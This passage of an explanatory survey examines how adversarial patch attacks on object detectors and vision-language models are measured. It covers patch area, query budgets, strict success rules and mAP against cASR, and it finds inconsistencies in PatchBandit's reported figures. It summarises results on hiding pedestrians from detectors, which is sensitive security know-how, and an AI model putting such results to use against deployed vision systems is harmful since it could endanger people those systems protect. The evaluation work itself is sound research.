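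Small differences in a patch's side length matter more than they seem to, because area grows with the square of the length. Zhang and colleagues found that a patch 1.5 times as wide, with 2.25 times the area, cancelled the benefit of one defence. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) found that defences locate larger patches more easily but protect the detector less well against them.

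### The number of patches

An attacker can use the same area for one patch or split it among several. *RPATTACK* (2021) starts from scattered changes and keeps the pixels that matter most. On the sheep images of the VOC 2007 benchmark, it hid every object from YOLOv4 and Faster R-CNN when it could use any number of separate regions. With at most ten regions, it still hid 99.7% of objects from YOLOv4 and 98.4% from Faster R-CNN. The limit therefore made little difference in this test, which covered only image files, one class of animal, and patterns tailored to each image.

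*SpaNN* (2025) tested one, two and four patches with a fixed total area, and found that two patches worked less well than one against object detectors. However, the researchers made the two-patch version by rescaling, reshaping and moving a single patch, without optimising it again. The result therefore shows that splitting up a finished pattern weakens it, but not whether two patches designed as a pair would also be weaker than one.

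### Queries

A query is one run of the target model on one image. How easily an attacker can make many queries depends on whether they have their own copy of the model. Park, Miller and McLaughlin (2024), in *Hard-label based Small Query Black-box Adversarial Attack*, note that some image-recognition systems can process more than 1,000 images per second, so 1,000 queries may take only a second on an attacker's own copy of the detector. Queries to someone else's online service cost money and can attract attention. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity* (2026) describes a monitor for image classifiers that detected an attacker's series of similar queries after an average of 20 queries for small CIFAR-10 pictures and 45 for ImageNet photographs.

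The unit used to measure the attack budget also varies. Scionis and colleagues, whose attackers know the model's parameters, count both the forward pass and the backward pass that computes the gradient. Other researchers count rounds of their algorithm, each of which can contain many queries.

### PatchBandit, a patch that grows

*Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* presents PatchBandit, an attack that accounts for both patch area and the number of detector queries. The attacker sees the detector's boxes and scores but not its parameters. The patch starts small, with random colours. In each round, the program picks a position from a grid, based on which kinds of position have worked so far (for example, near an object or on strong texture). It then runs the detector on several random variations of the patch and shifts the pixels towards those that lowered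 the score most, as a substitute for using the gradient. If the score stops improving for a set number of rounds, the program enlarges the patch to the next size.

The rule for success is strict about scores. Let s₀ be the score of the image's most confident class before the attack, and c the highest score that this class still gets anywhere in the image once the patch is there. The attack succeeds only if

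s₀ − c ≥ 0.25 and c ≤ 0.10.

A "dog" detection counts as a success if its confidence falls from 0.90 to 0.08. A fall from 0.90 to 0.15 does not count, even though a detector with a threshold of 0.25 would no longer report the dog. A fall from 0.30 to 0.08 does not count either, because the drop is only 0.22. The program tests the untransformed image with the patch in it, so a good average over random transformations is not enough.

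The rule allows another label to replace the old one. In one example, a patch changes a "boat" with a score of 0.91 into a "cat" with a score of 0.92, and this counts as a success as long as no "boat" above 0.10 remains. The success rates therefore include both objects that were hidden and objects that were relabelled.

PatchBandit attacked three detectors: YOLOv5 (one-stage), Faster R-CNN (two-stage) and YOLOS (a transformer). The ranges below cover several versions of the attack.

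| | YOLOv5 | Faster R-CNN | YOLOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success with a patch of up to 40 pixels | 20–30% | 50–60% | – |
| Success with up to 80 pixels | 43–50% | 70–80% | 40–42% |
| Success with up to 160 pixels | 65–70% | 86–87% | about 60% |
| Overall success, standard version | 77.5% | 89.7% | 59.1% |
| Patch fixed at 80 pixels | 48.2% | 66.2% | 36.0% |
| Patch fixed at 160 pixels | 71.1% | 79.6% | 55.4% |
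| Median area, standard version | 8.32% | 0.92% | 8.32% |

Many images need only a small patch, and attacks on Faster R-CNN need the smallest. On all three detectors, the growing patch also beat the patch that started at the full 160 pixels, so success depends on more than patch area.

Two of these numbers warrant caution. The size curve for YOLOv5 ends roughly 8 to 12 points below the overall success rate, although the two should meet at the largest size. For Faster R-CNN, the results table lists a drop in confidence of 0.075. If 89.7% of images had met the rule, confidence would have dropped by at least 0.25 in each of them, so neither the average nor the median drop could be as low as 0.075. Either the column measures something else or the Faster R-CNN experiment used a different rule.

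A larger patch can partly substitute for more queries, and vice versa. When the program waited fewer rounds before enlarging the patch, the median number of queries for YOLOv5 fell from 1,079 to 529 with no change in median area. For Faster R-CNN, the median fell only from 177 to 155 queries, while the median area more than doubled, from 0.92% to 2.08%. With the patch fixed at 160 pixels, the median for YOLOv5 was 133 queries.

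For the physical test, the researchers printed a patch for a bottle and reported results for only four camera conditions, at distances of 40 to 54 centimetres. On the original bottle, YOLOv5's top prediction was "chair" from the front and "tvmonitor" at a slight tilt. On two other bottles, the top prediction was still "bottle", with scores of 0.41 and 0.81 and a badly placed box. The paper counts all four as errors caused by the patch, but the last two would not meet its own strict rule.

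### 49 calls or 1,079?

The text of the PatchBandit paper puts the median cost on YOLOv5 at 49 calls to the detector. The main results table has 1,079. The two figures fit together if 49 is the number of rounds:

22 × 49 + 1 = 1,079.

Each round would then use 22 calls, plus one call for the original image. For 8 rounds on Faster R-CNN, this gives the 177 calls in the table. The formula also matches the other YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN entries, except for a version that tests extra transformed views. That version fits 31 calls per round, probably because the extra views need extra calls. So 1,079 is almost certainly the number of queries.

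The difference affects one of the paper's main claims, that PatchBandit needs over three orders of magnitude fewer queries than an earlier attack that used about 110,000. At 1,079 queries, PatchBandit uses about 100 times fewer. The earlier attack also produced a universal patch, whereas PatchBandit starts again for every image, so after about 100 images it would have used as many queries as the earlier attack.

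The paper also calculates its joint cost J inconsistently. J should be the median number of queries times the median area as a fraction of the image, and the printed value for YOLOS follows this formula (290 × 0.0832 ≈ 24.1). The values for YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN use rounds instead of queries, and divide both the rounds and the area by the success rate. For YOLOv5, that gives (49 / 0.775) × (0.0832 / 0.775), or about 6.8.

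| Joint cost J | YOLOv5 | Faster R-CNN | YOLOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| As printed | 6.8 | 0.09 | 24.1 |
| Stated formula, with the table's query counts | 89.8 | 1.6 | 24.1 |
| The same, if YOLOS's 290 are rounds of 22 calls | 89.8 | 1.6 | 531 |

According to the printed figures, YOLOS takes the most calls to attack. Applying the stated formula to the table's own counts puts YOLOv5 highest instead, by a factor of almost four. But the YOLOS count may also be in rounds, because it is 290 in both of the paper's tables, while the other two detectors' figures differ between tables, and it doesn't fit the pattern of 22 calls per round plus one. If it is in rounds, YOLOS needs about 6,400 calls, the most of the three. Faster R-CNN needs the fewest under all of these readings.

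The ranking of PatchBandit's versions also changes. On YOLOv5, the version with extra transformed views has a slightly lower printed cost than the standard one (6.75 against 6.79) but makes 47% more calls.

Even a correct J would be of limited use for printed patches, because halving the area changes J as much as halving the queries does. An attacker makes the queries once, before printing, but the printed area remains visible to everyone who walks past.

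### The same pixels, three goals

A budget that is ample for one goal can be far too small for another. *Out-of-the-box* (Navaratnarajah, Kelly and Chockler, 2025) shows this with BlackCAtt, an attack that alters selected pixels in an image file. It first searches for a minimal set of pixels that still lets the detector report the object when everything else is masked, then disturbs only those pixels. For about 62% of YOLO's detections, some of these pixels lay outside the object's box, which may help explain how a pattern can affect the detection of an object it doesn't touch.

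In one experiment, every attack could change at most 0.5% of the image's values (L0 ≤ 0.005). In a 416 × 416 image, that is about the area of a 29 × 29 pixel square, although the changed pixels can be anywhere. The images were COCO photographs in which the detector had found exactly one object. Sparse-RS is an existing attack that changes few pixels and isn't limited to the minimal set.

| Goal, against YOLO | BlackCAtt | Sparse-RS |
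|---|---|---|
| Remove the detection | 58.2% | 76.9% |
| Change its class | 4.6% | 5.6% |
| Add a false detection | 65.3% | 88.2% |

With the same pixel budget, removal succeeded more than twelve times as often as relabelling. This agrees with Li and Shafto's finding that objects are easier to hide than to mislabel. Adding objects was easiest, but any false detection counted as a success, whatever its class or location.

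The detector may not be the only reason that relabelling objects is harder than removing them. On RT-DETR, a transformer detector, BlackCAtt's removal rate was about 17% and its addition rate about 90%, while relabelling almost always failed. Navaratnarajah and colleagues suspect that the loss does too little to guide the search towards changing an object's class. If so, an attack with a better loss might relabel more objects with the same number of pixels.

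BlackCAtt's success rates also fell in images where YOLO had found several objects, to 16.0% for removing objects, 1.1% for relabelling them and 15.7% for adding new ones. The main figures therefore apply to unusually simple images.

The experiments also show that limiting one budget does not limit the others. Square Attack, another existing method, had a limit on L2 but none on the number of pixels it could change, and it altered 98.7% of the image's values on average. When the researchers restricted it to the pixels that BlackCAtt selects, it altered 7.2% of the values and removed nearly as many detections (24.0%, compared with 27.7% without the restriction).

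BlackCAtt changes fewer pixels than Sparse-RS but needs more queries. For removal from YOLO, it used about five times as many, counting those needed to find the minimal set. The attack itself averaged 133 queries, against 432 for Sparse-RS, but finding the set took about 2,125 more per image. An attacker can reuse the set for all three goals, but BlackCAtt's total is still higher, at about 2,500 queries against 1,470 for Sparse-RS.

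### Success-against-budget curves

A success rate at one budget is a single point on a curve. For each image x, let d(x) be the smallest budget with which the attack succeeds. The curve is the share of the N test images that the attacker can handle with a budget of b:

S(b) = (number of images with d(x) ≤ b) / N.

The curve of attack success against budget can only rise as the budget grows. Scionis and colleagues plot the same information as the share of images a classifier still gets right, so their curve can only fall. The budget can be a norm, a patch size or a number of queries. For example, *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* (2019) plots success against the number of queries, up to 5,000.

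The whole curve matters because curves can cross. Park and colleagues attacked a classifier of small images with several methods. They limited the L2 norm of the change to 10% of the image's own norm, limited the queries as well, and counted an attack that exceeded either limit as a failure. Two of the methods did as follows:

| Queries allowed | 100 | 250 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSJA | 1.2% | 9.7% | 33.2% | 60.5% |
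| Sign-Opt | 8.5% | 10.5% | 11.4% | 32.1% |

Sign-Opt would appear to be the stronger attack in a test with 100 queries, but HSJA would appear stronger by a factor of three in a test with 500. Scionis and colleagues found that rankings of defended models also change with the budget, with 17 defences on the CIFAR-10 benchmark moving by at least five places as the L2 limit changed.

To compare two papers that each give only one success rate, readers need to know at least which limits applied. *Back in Black* (2021) proposes a short code with three yes-or-no entries, which record whether success requires a wrong class, whether the attack has a query limit, and whether it has a limit on the change. In the paper's example, two attacks on the same classifier have reported success rates of 92.2% and 100%. The second attack is better only if both had to obey the same limits.

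A measured curve depends on the attack as well as the model. A search may find a budget that works but is larger than necessary, so the true curve lies on or above the measured one. Scionis and colleagues reduce this error by running a pool of attacks and keeping the smallest successful change for each image. PatchBandit's size curve has the same weakness. When the program waited fewer rounds before enlarging the patch, the median area on the same detector, YOLOS, rose from 8.32% to 14.79%.

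### Why the median over successes is too low

Papers often summarize a budget as a median, and many compute it over successful attacks only. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026), for example, the success rates cover all images that the classifier originally got right, while the medians for the size and spread of the change normally cover only the successes. This is reasonable because a failed attack has no successful change to measure, but the median then measures only how much change the attacker needed on the images where the attack worked.

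Suppose two attacks each try ten images, with a limit of 1,000 queries per image.

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Queries in successful attacks | 50, 100, 150, 200 | 50, 100, 150, 200, 600, 700, 800, 900 |
| Failures | 6 | 2 |
| Median over successes | 125 | 400 |
| Median over all ten images | more than 1,000 | 650 |

B succeeds on every image that A does, with the same number of modifications, and on four harder images too. Its median number of modifications over successful attacks is still more than three times A's, because A fails on the harder images and its median therefore excludes them.

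The remedy is to include failed attacks and count them as needing at least the limit. *Switching Transferable Gradient Directions for Query-Efficient Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2020) reports its results both without failures and with failures set to the limit of 10,000 queries. If more than half of the attacks succeed, the median that includes failures is correct, because it doesn't depend on how far above the limit the failures would have gone. If fewer than half succeed, the calculated median equals the limit, and the true median is at least that high. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019) plots no line for the median change in such cases. An average depends on the value given to every failure, so any failure can make it wrong.

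Leaving failed attacks out of the average can greatly lower the reported number of queries. Navaratnarajah and colleagues list an average of 274 queries for Square Attack to remove objects from YOLO's detections, with a success rate of 27.7% and a limit of 3,500 rounds. That average must cover successes only. If one round is one query and each failure counts as 3,500 queries, the average over all attempts is about 2,600.

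PatchBandit's median areas, by contrast, seem to include the failures. On YOLOS, the reported median is 8.32% of the image, which corresponds to a 120-pixel patch, about the size at which the attack has succeeded on half of all images. A median over successes alone would be at most 3.70%, because the attack had already succeeded on 40 to 42% of images with patches of up to 80 pixels, more than half of its eventual successes. The same table also gives an area per success of 4.58%. This looks like the average over successful attacks, because for the patch fixed at 160 pixels the same column shows exactly that patch's area, 14.79%. Counting only the successes would make the patch seem roughly half as large as the attacker needs for an even chance of success.

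## How is success measured when the pattern is pasted into image files?

In a digital test, a researcher takes labelled photographs, pastes the pattern onto the objects or beside them, runs the detector and compares its boxes with the correct ones. The researcher can then run the detector on the same photographs without the pattern, or with a plain patch in its place. Digital tests therefore take little effort and can be repeated exactly. But researchers summarize the results in different ways, so one test can produce several quite different success rates.

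### One test, five results

Suppose 100 photographs each show one person. The detector finds 95 of the people with no patch, 80 with a plain gray patch pasted on each person's chest, and 40 with an adversarial patch of the same size. Of those 40 people, 38 are also found with the gray patch.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Raw failure | 60 / 100 | 60% |
| Relative fall in recall | (95 − 40) / 95 | 57.9% |
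| Attack gain over no patch | 60 − 5 | 55 points |
| Attack gain over a gray patch | 60 − 20 | 40 points |
| cASR | (80 − 38) / 80 | 52.5% |

The raw failure count includes five people whom the detector misses even without a patch. Attack gain is the number of failures with the adversarial patch minus the number in a comparison set, which can be the same images with no patch or with a plain gray patch on each person's chest. The gain is 15 points lower when measured against the gray patch, because the gray patch alone hides 15 people whom the detector would otherwise find.

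Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, introduced the conditional attack success rate (cASR). It is the share of images on which the adversarial patch makes the model fail, counting only images where the model still finds the person under the gray patch. In the example, the adversarial patch hides 42 of those 80 people. With the adversarial patch, the model also detects two people whom the gray patch had hidden, so the gain over gray is 40 points, not 42.

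Raw failure is the relevant measure for someone who wants to walk past a camera undetected, since it doesn't matter to them whether the pattern or the mere covering hid them. To find out whether the optimised pattern adds anything, one needs the gain over gray or cASR. Liang and colleagues prefer cASR because subtraction can understate the pattern's effect when the gray patch alone causes most of the detection failures. If the gray patch left only 20 of 100 people detected and the adversarial patch hid all 100, the gain would be 20 points but cASR would be 100%.

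That 100% would come from only 20 people, so cASR should be reported with the count. *InfraPatch* (2026), a study of patches against vision-language models for infrared images, reports the number of valid images, the number of successes and a 95% Wilson interval, a range of underlying rates compatible with the count. For 42 successes out of 80, the interval runs from about 42% to 63%.

"Attack success rate" (ASR) can refer to more than one row of the table. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual formula as 1 − TP/TP′, where TP is the number of objects correctly detected under attack and TP′ is the number of boxes the detector should find. If those boxes are drawn by hand, TP′ is 100 and the ASR is 60%. But many researchers, including Thys and colleagues, use the detector's own output on the clean images as the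 correct answers. TP′ is then 95 and the ASR is 57.9%, if the 40 people still found are among those 95.

### mAP mixes several kinds of failure

Most papers on patches report the fall in mean average precision (mAP). In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026), for example, a patch trained on YOLOv9 cut that detector's mAP to 6.95% on INRIA, a set of pedestrian photographs. A low mAP doesn't show which kind of error the detector makes, because mAP falls when the detector misses objects, mislabels them, places boxes badly, or gives false boxes higher confidence than correct ones.

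The earlier example with three people and a coat stand had an average precision of 0.92. Adding one phantom "person" with a score of 0.95 would lower it to 0.59, although the detector would still find all three people. If the phantom's score were 0.20, average precision would stay the same because the phantom would rank below every correct box.

Cao and colleagues describe two ways in which mAP overstates how well a patch hides people. The patch may break up a person's box into several smaller ones, or leave a single box around the upper body. If a person's true box is 300 pixels high and the detector's box covers only the top 140 pixels at full width, the IoU is 0.47, just under the usual threshold of 0.5, so the person counts as missed. In their examples, mAP drops to almost zero although every person is still at least partly detected. The usual ASR has the same problem because it uses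 the same IoU threshold. Cao and colleagues argue that a car would still brake for the smaller box, which is plausible but also depends on the car's software.

The usual hiding losses may contribute to the problem. They lower the scores of the best boxes, so a worse-fitting box with a moderate score can take their place.

mAP can also understate an attack. If a patch reduces the average precision for "person" from 0.8 to zero and leaves the other 79 COCO classes alone, mAP falls by one percentage point. It therefore helps to report the attacked class separately. In its comparison of 11 defences, *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* found that the average precision of the attacked object agreed closely with how well a defence worked, whereas accuracy in locating the patch did not.

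Zhang, Qin and Wang (2026), in *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection*, report missed objects and false detections next to mAP. They attacked a YOLOv5 model that finds ships in radar images, again only in image files:

| Attack | mAP at IoU 0.5 | Ships missed | False detections per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.9% | 4.0% | 0.043 |
| DPatch | 90.4% | 6.5% | 0.052 |
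| Lee and Kolter's method | 92.2% | 8.7% | 0.143 |
| Their own method | 37.2% | 41.3% | 1.021 |

DPatch is a stronger attack than Lee and Kolter's when measured by mAP, but weaker by the other two measures. This may be because mAP covers all confidence thresholds, while the other two measures need a fixed one. The difference between the two attacks may also be noise, since the test used only 100 images.

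### Success per object and per image

When an image shows several people, researchers also have to decide whether to count people or images. Suppose the patch hides each of three people in an image with a probability of 50%, independently of the others. The success rate per person is 50%. The success rate per image is 87.5% if hiding at least one person counts as success, and 12.5% if all three must be hidden.

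Cao and colleagues count an image as a success if at least one person is hidden, because a single unseen pedestrian is enough for an accident. They call this measure the practical attack success rate (PASR). A person counts as hidden only if no predicted box touches their true box at all, which is an unusually strict definition. In a crowd, a correct box around one person will often touch the true box of the next, who then counts as seen even if the detector missed them completely. PASR is therefore stricter than the usual ASR for each person but more lenient for each image, and neither can be converted into the other.

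Nguyen and colleagues list two further measures for hiding attacks. The "image-level blind degree" is the share of images in which the detector still finds at least one object, and the "instance-level blind degree" is the average number of objects it still finds per image. Despite the name, a high blind degree means the attack has failed. In the three-person example, the two measures would be 87.5% and 1.5.

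### Chosen labels and false objects

*Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores* (2025) measures hiding, creating and altering attacks separately. For hiding attacks, the measure is the share of objects that disappear. For creating attacks, it is the number of false detections of the target class relative to the number of objects in the image. An altering attack succeeds only if the original object disappears and the target class appears.

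A relabelling attack must remove the correct detection as well as add the wrong one. Many detectors run non-maximum suppression separately for each class, so a bottle can keep its "bottle" box while gaining a "can" box in the same place. A measure that counts only "can" boxes would record this as a success. *BadDet+* (2026), a study of backdoors (attacks planted in a model during training), therefore adds a true detection rate, which measures how often the correct detection remains. A real relabelling attack needs a high attack success rate (ASR) and a low true detection rate.

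For false objects, the term "false positive rate" has at least two definitions. Nguyen and colleagues divide the number of false detections by the sum of false detections and true negatives. A true negative would be a place where the detector correctly reports no object, but an image has no definite number of such places. Under the other definition, the rate is the share of all detections that are false, which can rise without any new false boxes. If a detector returns 95 correct boxes and 5 false ones, the rate is 5%. If a patch then hides 55 people, leaving 40 correct boxes and the same 5 false ones, the rate is 11%.

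Counting false detections per image avoids both problems, but it doesn't measure whether the false object has the class and position the attacker wanted. *Structured Universal Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection for Video Sequences* (2025) uses a box ratio, the number of boxes in the attacked video divided by the number in the clean one. The ratio is zero if every box disappears and above one if the attack adds more boxes than it removes. But if a detector loses ten real objects and gains ten false ones, the ratio is one, the same as for an attack that has no effect.

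| Measure | Hidden object | Relabelled object | False object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in mAP | counts | counts | counts if it outranks correct boxes |
| Fall in recall | counts | counts as a miss | no effect |
| ASR for hiding, cASR | counts | usually counts as hidden | no effect |
| Targeted success | no effect | counts if the label is the chosen one | counts if class and place are the chosen ones |
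| False detections per image | no effect | counts as a false box | counts |

Attack gain is a subtraction, so it covers whatever kind of failure the researcher counted in the first place.

### Why published attacks are hard to rank

Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*, compared how recent papers had tested their attacks. The benchmark, from February 2026, concentrates on digital attacks that change the whole image instead of adding a patch. Six of the attacks they list show the problem:

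| Attack | Goal | Success measure in the original paper | Measure of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSFD | any wrong output | mAP | L∞ |
| CAA | relabelling | success rate | L∞ |
| EBAD | relabelling | success rate | L∞ |
| ASC | hiding | success rate | L0 |
| ShiftAttack | moving boxes | success rate | L2, SSIM (an image-similarity score) |
| Phantom Sponges | false objects, delay | number of false objects, time, recall | L2 |

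The definition of success varies across the four rates. For EBAD, an attack succeeds only if the detector gives the chosen label to a box with an IoU above 0.3. ASC treats a detection as correct if its IoU is above 0.5 and its confidence is above a threshold that varies with the detector. ShiftAttack succeeds on an object only if the correct box is gone and a false box with the same label still overlaps the object. Removing every detection of an object would therefore count as a success under ASC but not under ShiftAttack.

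The three attacks with an L∞ budget also use its symbol, ε, differently. In EBAD, ε limits the total change to a pixel, while in CAA it limits the change at each step. OSFD with ε = 5 produces images in which some pixels have changed by 7. (Winter and colleagues use brightness values from 0 to 255.)

They then reran four of the attacks on the same data, with detectors trained on COCO and tested on VOC 2007 at an IoU threshold of 0.5. They left out physical attacks because nobody can standardize printing and light in a digital benchmark, and patches because a patch's attack budget is its size and appearance. The results show how much a ranking of attacks depends on the metric, but they don't rank patches.

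Besides mAP, Winter and colleagues used two measures of their own. AP_loc is average precision with all classes merged into one, so a wrong label does no harm. The classification success ratio (CSR) is the share of real objects that the detector finds with the correct label. For YOLOv3, the relative drops were as follows (ε was 30 for CAA and EBAD, and EBAD and OSFD used YOLOv3 itself to make the changes):

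| Attack | Drop in mAP | Drop in AP_loc | Drop in CSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAA | 92.1% | 52.1% | 67.8% |
| EBAD | 74.5% | 19.5% | 51.0% |
| OSFD | 91.3% | 93.5% | 70.2% |
| Phantom Sponges | 16.0% | 10.1% | 11.4% |

CAA and OSFD are almost equal in mAP but differ in AP_loc, because the detector still places many boxes correctly under CAA and very few under OSFD. Phantom Sponges is designed to add false objects while keeping the real ones, so the small drop in CSR that makes it look like the weakest attack by far is intended. It also uses one universal pattern for all images, which puts it at a disadvantage against attacks tailored to each image.

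CSR depends on localization failures, although Winter and colleagues describe it as independent of them. Its formula divides by all real objects, so every missed object lowers the score. In the example with 100 people, CSR would fall from 95% to 40% without a single wrong label. Dividing by the number of objects the detector located would isolate the labelling errors.

CSR is also useful because false boxes don't affect it. After the OSFD attack, YOLOv3 had an AP_loc of only 5.2% but a CSR of 25.6%, so it still found and correctly labelled about a quarter of the objects. Its average precision was close to zero, most likely because false boxes outranked the correct ones.

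Image size can affect measured success even more than the choice of metric. Winter and colleagues attacked the transformer detector DETR with AFOG, a method that resizes each image before changing it. DETR's mAP was 13.23% on the resized attacked images, but 66.56% after they scaled the same images back to their original size. They left AFOG out of the main comparison for this reason.

### How much does a plain patch hide?

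Patch attacks need a control that whole-image attacks don't, because a patch also covers part of the object. The control varies between papers. Thys and colleagues used random noise, and *Suppress with a Patch* (2022) used plain white.

The effect of covering people with a plain patch also varies between papers. *Eigenpatches* (2023) reports an mAP of about 0.73 without a patch and 0.46 with adversarial ones, at an IoU threshold of 0.5. Plain patches in eleven shades of gray gave 0.74, so covering people did not lower the score. In *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026), however, gray patches lowered average precision from 0.59 to 0.52, a relative loss of 12%. Researchers therefore have to measure the effect of covering for each model and patch size instead of subtracting a figure from an earlier paper.

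*InfraPatch* separates the effect of the pattern from that of its position by comparing the full attack with plain and random patches of the same area, and with an optimised patch in a random place.

Chance during training also affects the result. *Suppress with a Patch* describes ten training runs that differed only in their random seeds. Even after averaging over several rounds of training, the ASR varied by up to 3.75%. If the ASRs of two attacks differ by less than this and each attack was trained only once, the difference may well be due to chance.

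### Eleven models under the same test

In October 2026, Liang and colleagues applied the gray-patch control to six object detectors and five small vision-language models. They added all patches digitally and did not test printed patches or use a camera. The word "physical" in their paper's title refers to the kind of threat they have in mind.

They trained one patch for each model, with full access to its parameters, on 1,324 photographs, each showing exactly one person. The patch was centred on the person, and its sides were half as long as the shorter side of the person's box. For example, it covers 8.3% of a 100 × 300 pixel box. The training used EOT, with rotations of up to 20 degrees and small changes in brightness, and added the NPS and TV terms to the loss. For the detectors, the patch lowered the highest "person" score, or the match between an image region and the word "person". For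 the vision-language models, it lowered the probability of the token that begins a box.

The test set had 331 other photographs from COCO, PASCAL VOC and AdvT-Shirt, a collection of people in patterned shirts. If G is the set of images on which a model finds the person under the gray patch, then

cASR = (1/|G|) · Σ over i in G of fᵢ,

where fᵢ is 1 if no reported box reaches an IoU of 0.5 with the true box under the adversarial patch, and 0 otherwise. Liang and colleagues then split the failures into three kinds: the model returns no box, a box that matches the patch (with an IoU of at least 0.5), or a box that matches neither the person nor the patch. All figures are percentages of G:

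| Model | Type | cASR | No box | Box on the patch | Box elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11s | fixed classes | 78.3 | 72.8 | 0.0 | 5.5 |
| YOLO26s | fixed classes | 65.3 | 62.2 | 0.0 | 3.1 |
| RT-DETRv2 | fixed classes | 61.9 | 53.5 | 0.0 | 8.4 |
| GDINO-Tiny | open vocabulary | 63.6 | 49.4 | 3.4 | 10.8 |
| GDINO-Base | open vocabulary | 54.9 | 29.9 | 10.7 | 14.3 |
| YOLO-World | open vocabulary | 18.2 | 15.6 | 0.7 | 1.8 |
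| InternVL3-2B | vision-language | 57.7 | 56.7 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| PaliGemma 2-3B | vision-language | 55.2 | 53.4 | 0.0 | 1.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | vision-language | 20.1 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 18.7 |
| LFM2.5-VL-3B | vision-language | 14.3 | 0.0 | 5.2 | 9.1 |
| MiniCPM-V 4.6 | vision-language | 9.2 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 8.1 |

Liang and colleagues conclude that vision-language models can be as vulnerable as detectors. This is true of two of the five, while the other three have some of the lowest rates in the table. Some differences are also small. PaliGemma's rate is 0.3 points (about one image) above GDINO-Base's, and each model had only one patch.

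The difference among the vision-language models seems to come from how they write their boxes. InternVL3 and PaliGemma 2 begin each box with a special token, so no box appears if the patch makes that token unlikely. The other three write the coordinates as ordinary text without such a token, so the patch can at most push the box away from the person. Their low rates may therefore reflect a poorly suited loss more than robust models. An attack designed to shift the coordinates might do better, but Liang and colleagues tested only suppression.

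The patches for YOLO11s, YOLO26s and InternVL3 each had a cASR of 100% on the AdvT-Shirt photographs. This is the smallest group, with only 41 images, so even a perfect score is compatible with an underlying rate of about 91%. On COCO, the rates for the same three models were 80.3%, 66.1% and 59.2%.

### The same patches on street scenes

Liang and colleagues also pasted the patches into 999 street photographs from the Waymo driving dataset, which they had not used for training. The "Found without a patch" column shows a share of all 999 images, and the other columns show shares of each model's gray set.

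| Model | Found without a patch | cASR | No box | Box on the patch | Box elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11s | 74.5 | 86.1 | 81.5 | 0.0 | 4.6 |
| YOLO26s | 75.5 | 38.7 | 31.0 | 0.0 | 7.6 |
| RT-DETRv2 | 65.8 | 80.4 | 61.2 | 0.5 | 18.7 |
| GDINO-Tiny | 89.8 | 62.1 | 8.8 | 16.6 | 36.7 |
| GDINO-Base | 90.7 | 40.2 | 1.4 | 18.0 | 20.9 |
| YOLO-World | 75.2 | 25.3 | 22.4 | 0.3 | 2.6 |
| InternVL3-2B | 27.6 | 35.4 | 4.6 | 1.3 | 29.5 |
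| PaliGemma 2-3B | 86.7 | 15.4 | 8.9 | 0.1 | 6.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 90.3 | 39.7 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 38.8 |
| LFM2.5-VL-3B | 87.8 | 5.8 | 0.0 | 1.1 | 4.7 |
| MiniCPM-V 4.6 | 51.1 | 9.6 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 9.3 |

The rates went up for some models and down for others. The kind of failure changed more consistently in GDINO-Tiny, GDINO-Base and InternVL3, which went from mostly returning no box to mostly returning a wrong one. Liang and colleagues consider wrong boxes more dangerous, because later software can detect that a box is missing but can't distinguish a misplaced box from a correct one. The claim about missing boxes is the weaker of the two. Every test image contained a person, so an empty answer was always an error, but on a real street a working detector also returns an empty answer when nobody is there.

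The Waymo figures also show a weakness of cASR. Each model has its own gray set, and these sets differ greatly in size. MiniCPM-V found about 510 people without a patch but only 366 with a gray one, so the gray patch alone made it miss at least 144 people. A raw failure rate would have included these misses as if the adversarial pattern had caused them. InternVL3 found about 276 people without a patch and 305 with a gray one, so in at least 29 images it found the person only when a gray square covered part of them. Failures on those 29 images may be due to poor baseline localization, although Liang and colleagues write that none of the failures they count are. Counting only images on which the model succeeds both without a patch and with a gray one would solve this problem.

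### How the thresholds move the result

For a hiding attack, raising the confidence threshold or the IoU threshold can only increase raw failure, because fewer boxes qualify as correct detections. For a relabelling or appearing attack the effect is the opposite, since the attacker's own box has to pass the same thresholds. cASR could in principle move either way, because a higher threshold also shrinks the gray set. In the tests by Liang and colleagues, it rose with the confidence threshold for all six detectors:

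| Confidence threshold | YOLO11s | YOLO26s | RT-DETRv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 67.2% | 40.7% | 34.7% |
| 0.25 | 73.1% | 56.7% | 49.8% |
| 0.5 | 78.3% | 65.3% | 61.9% |
| 0.7 | 83.8% | 67.9% | 68.6% |

| Confidence threshold | YOLO-World | GDINO-Tiny | GDINO-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11.1% | 4.5% | 3.6% |
| 0.2 | 16.8% | 29.3% | 22.5% |
| 0.3 | 18.2% | 63.6% | 54.9% |
| 0.4 | 23.1% | 81.2% | 77.4% |

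The main results use a threshold of 0.5 for the fixed-class detectors and 0.3 for the open-vocabulary ones. At 0.1, the two GDINO models would have had the lowest rates of all eleven models. A threshold that low usually admits many more false boxes, but these don't affect cASR, because one correct box is enough for the person to count as found. A table of cASR at several thresholds should therefore also give the number of false detections per image. It can also list how far the target's score dropped, as *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* does next to its strict success rate.

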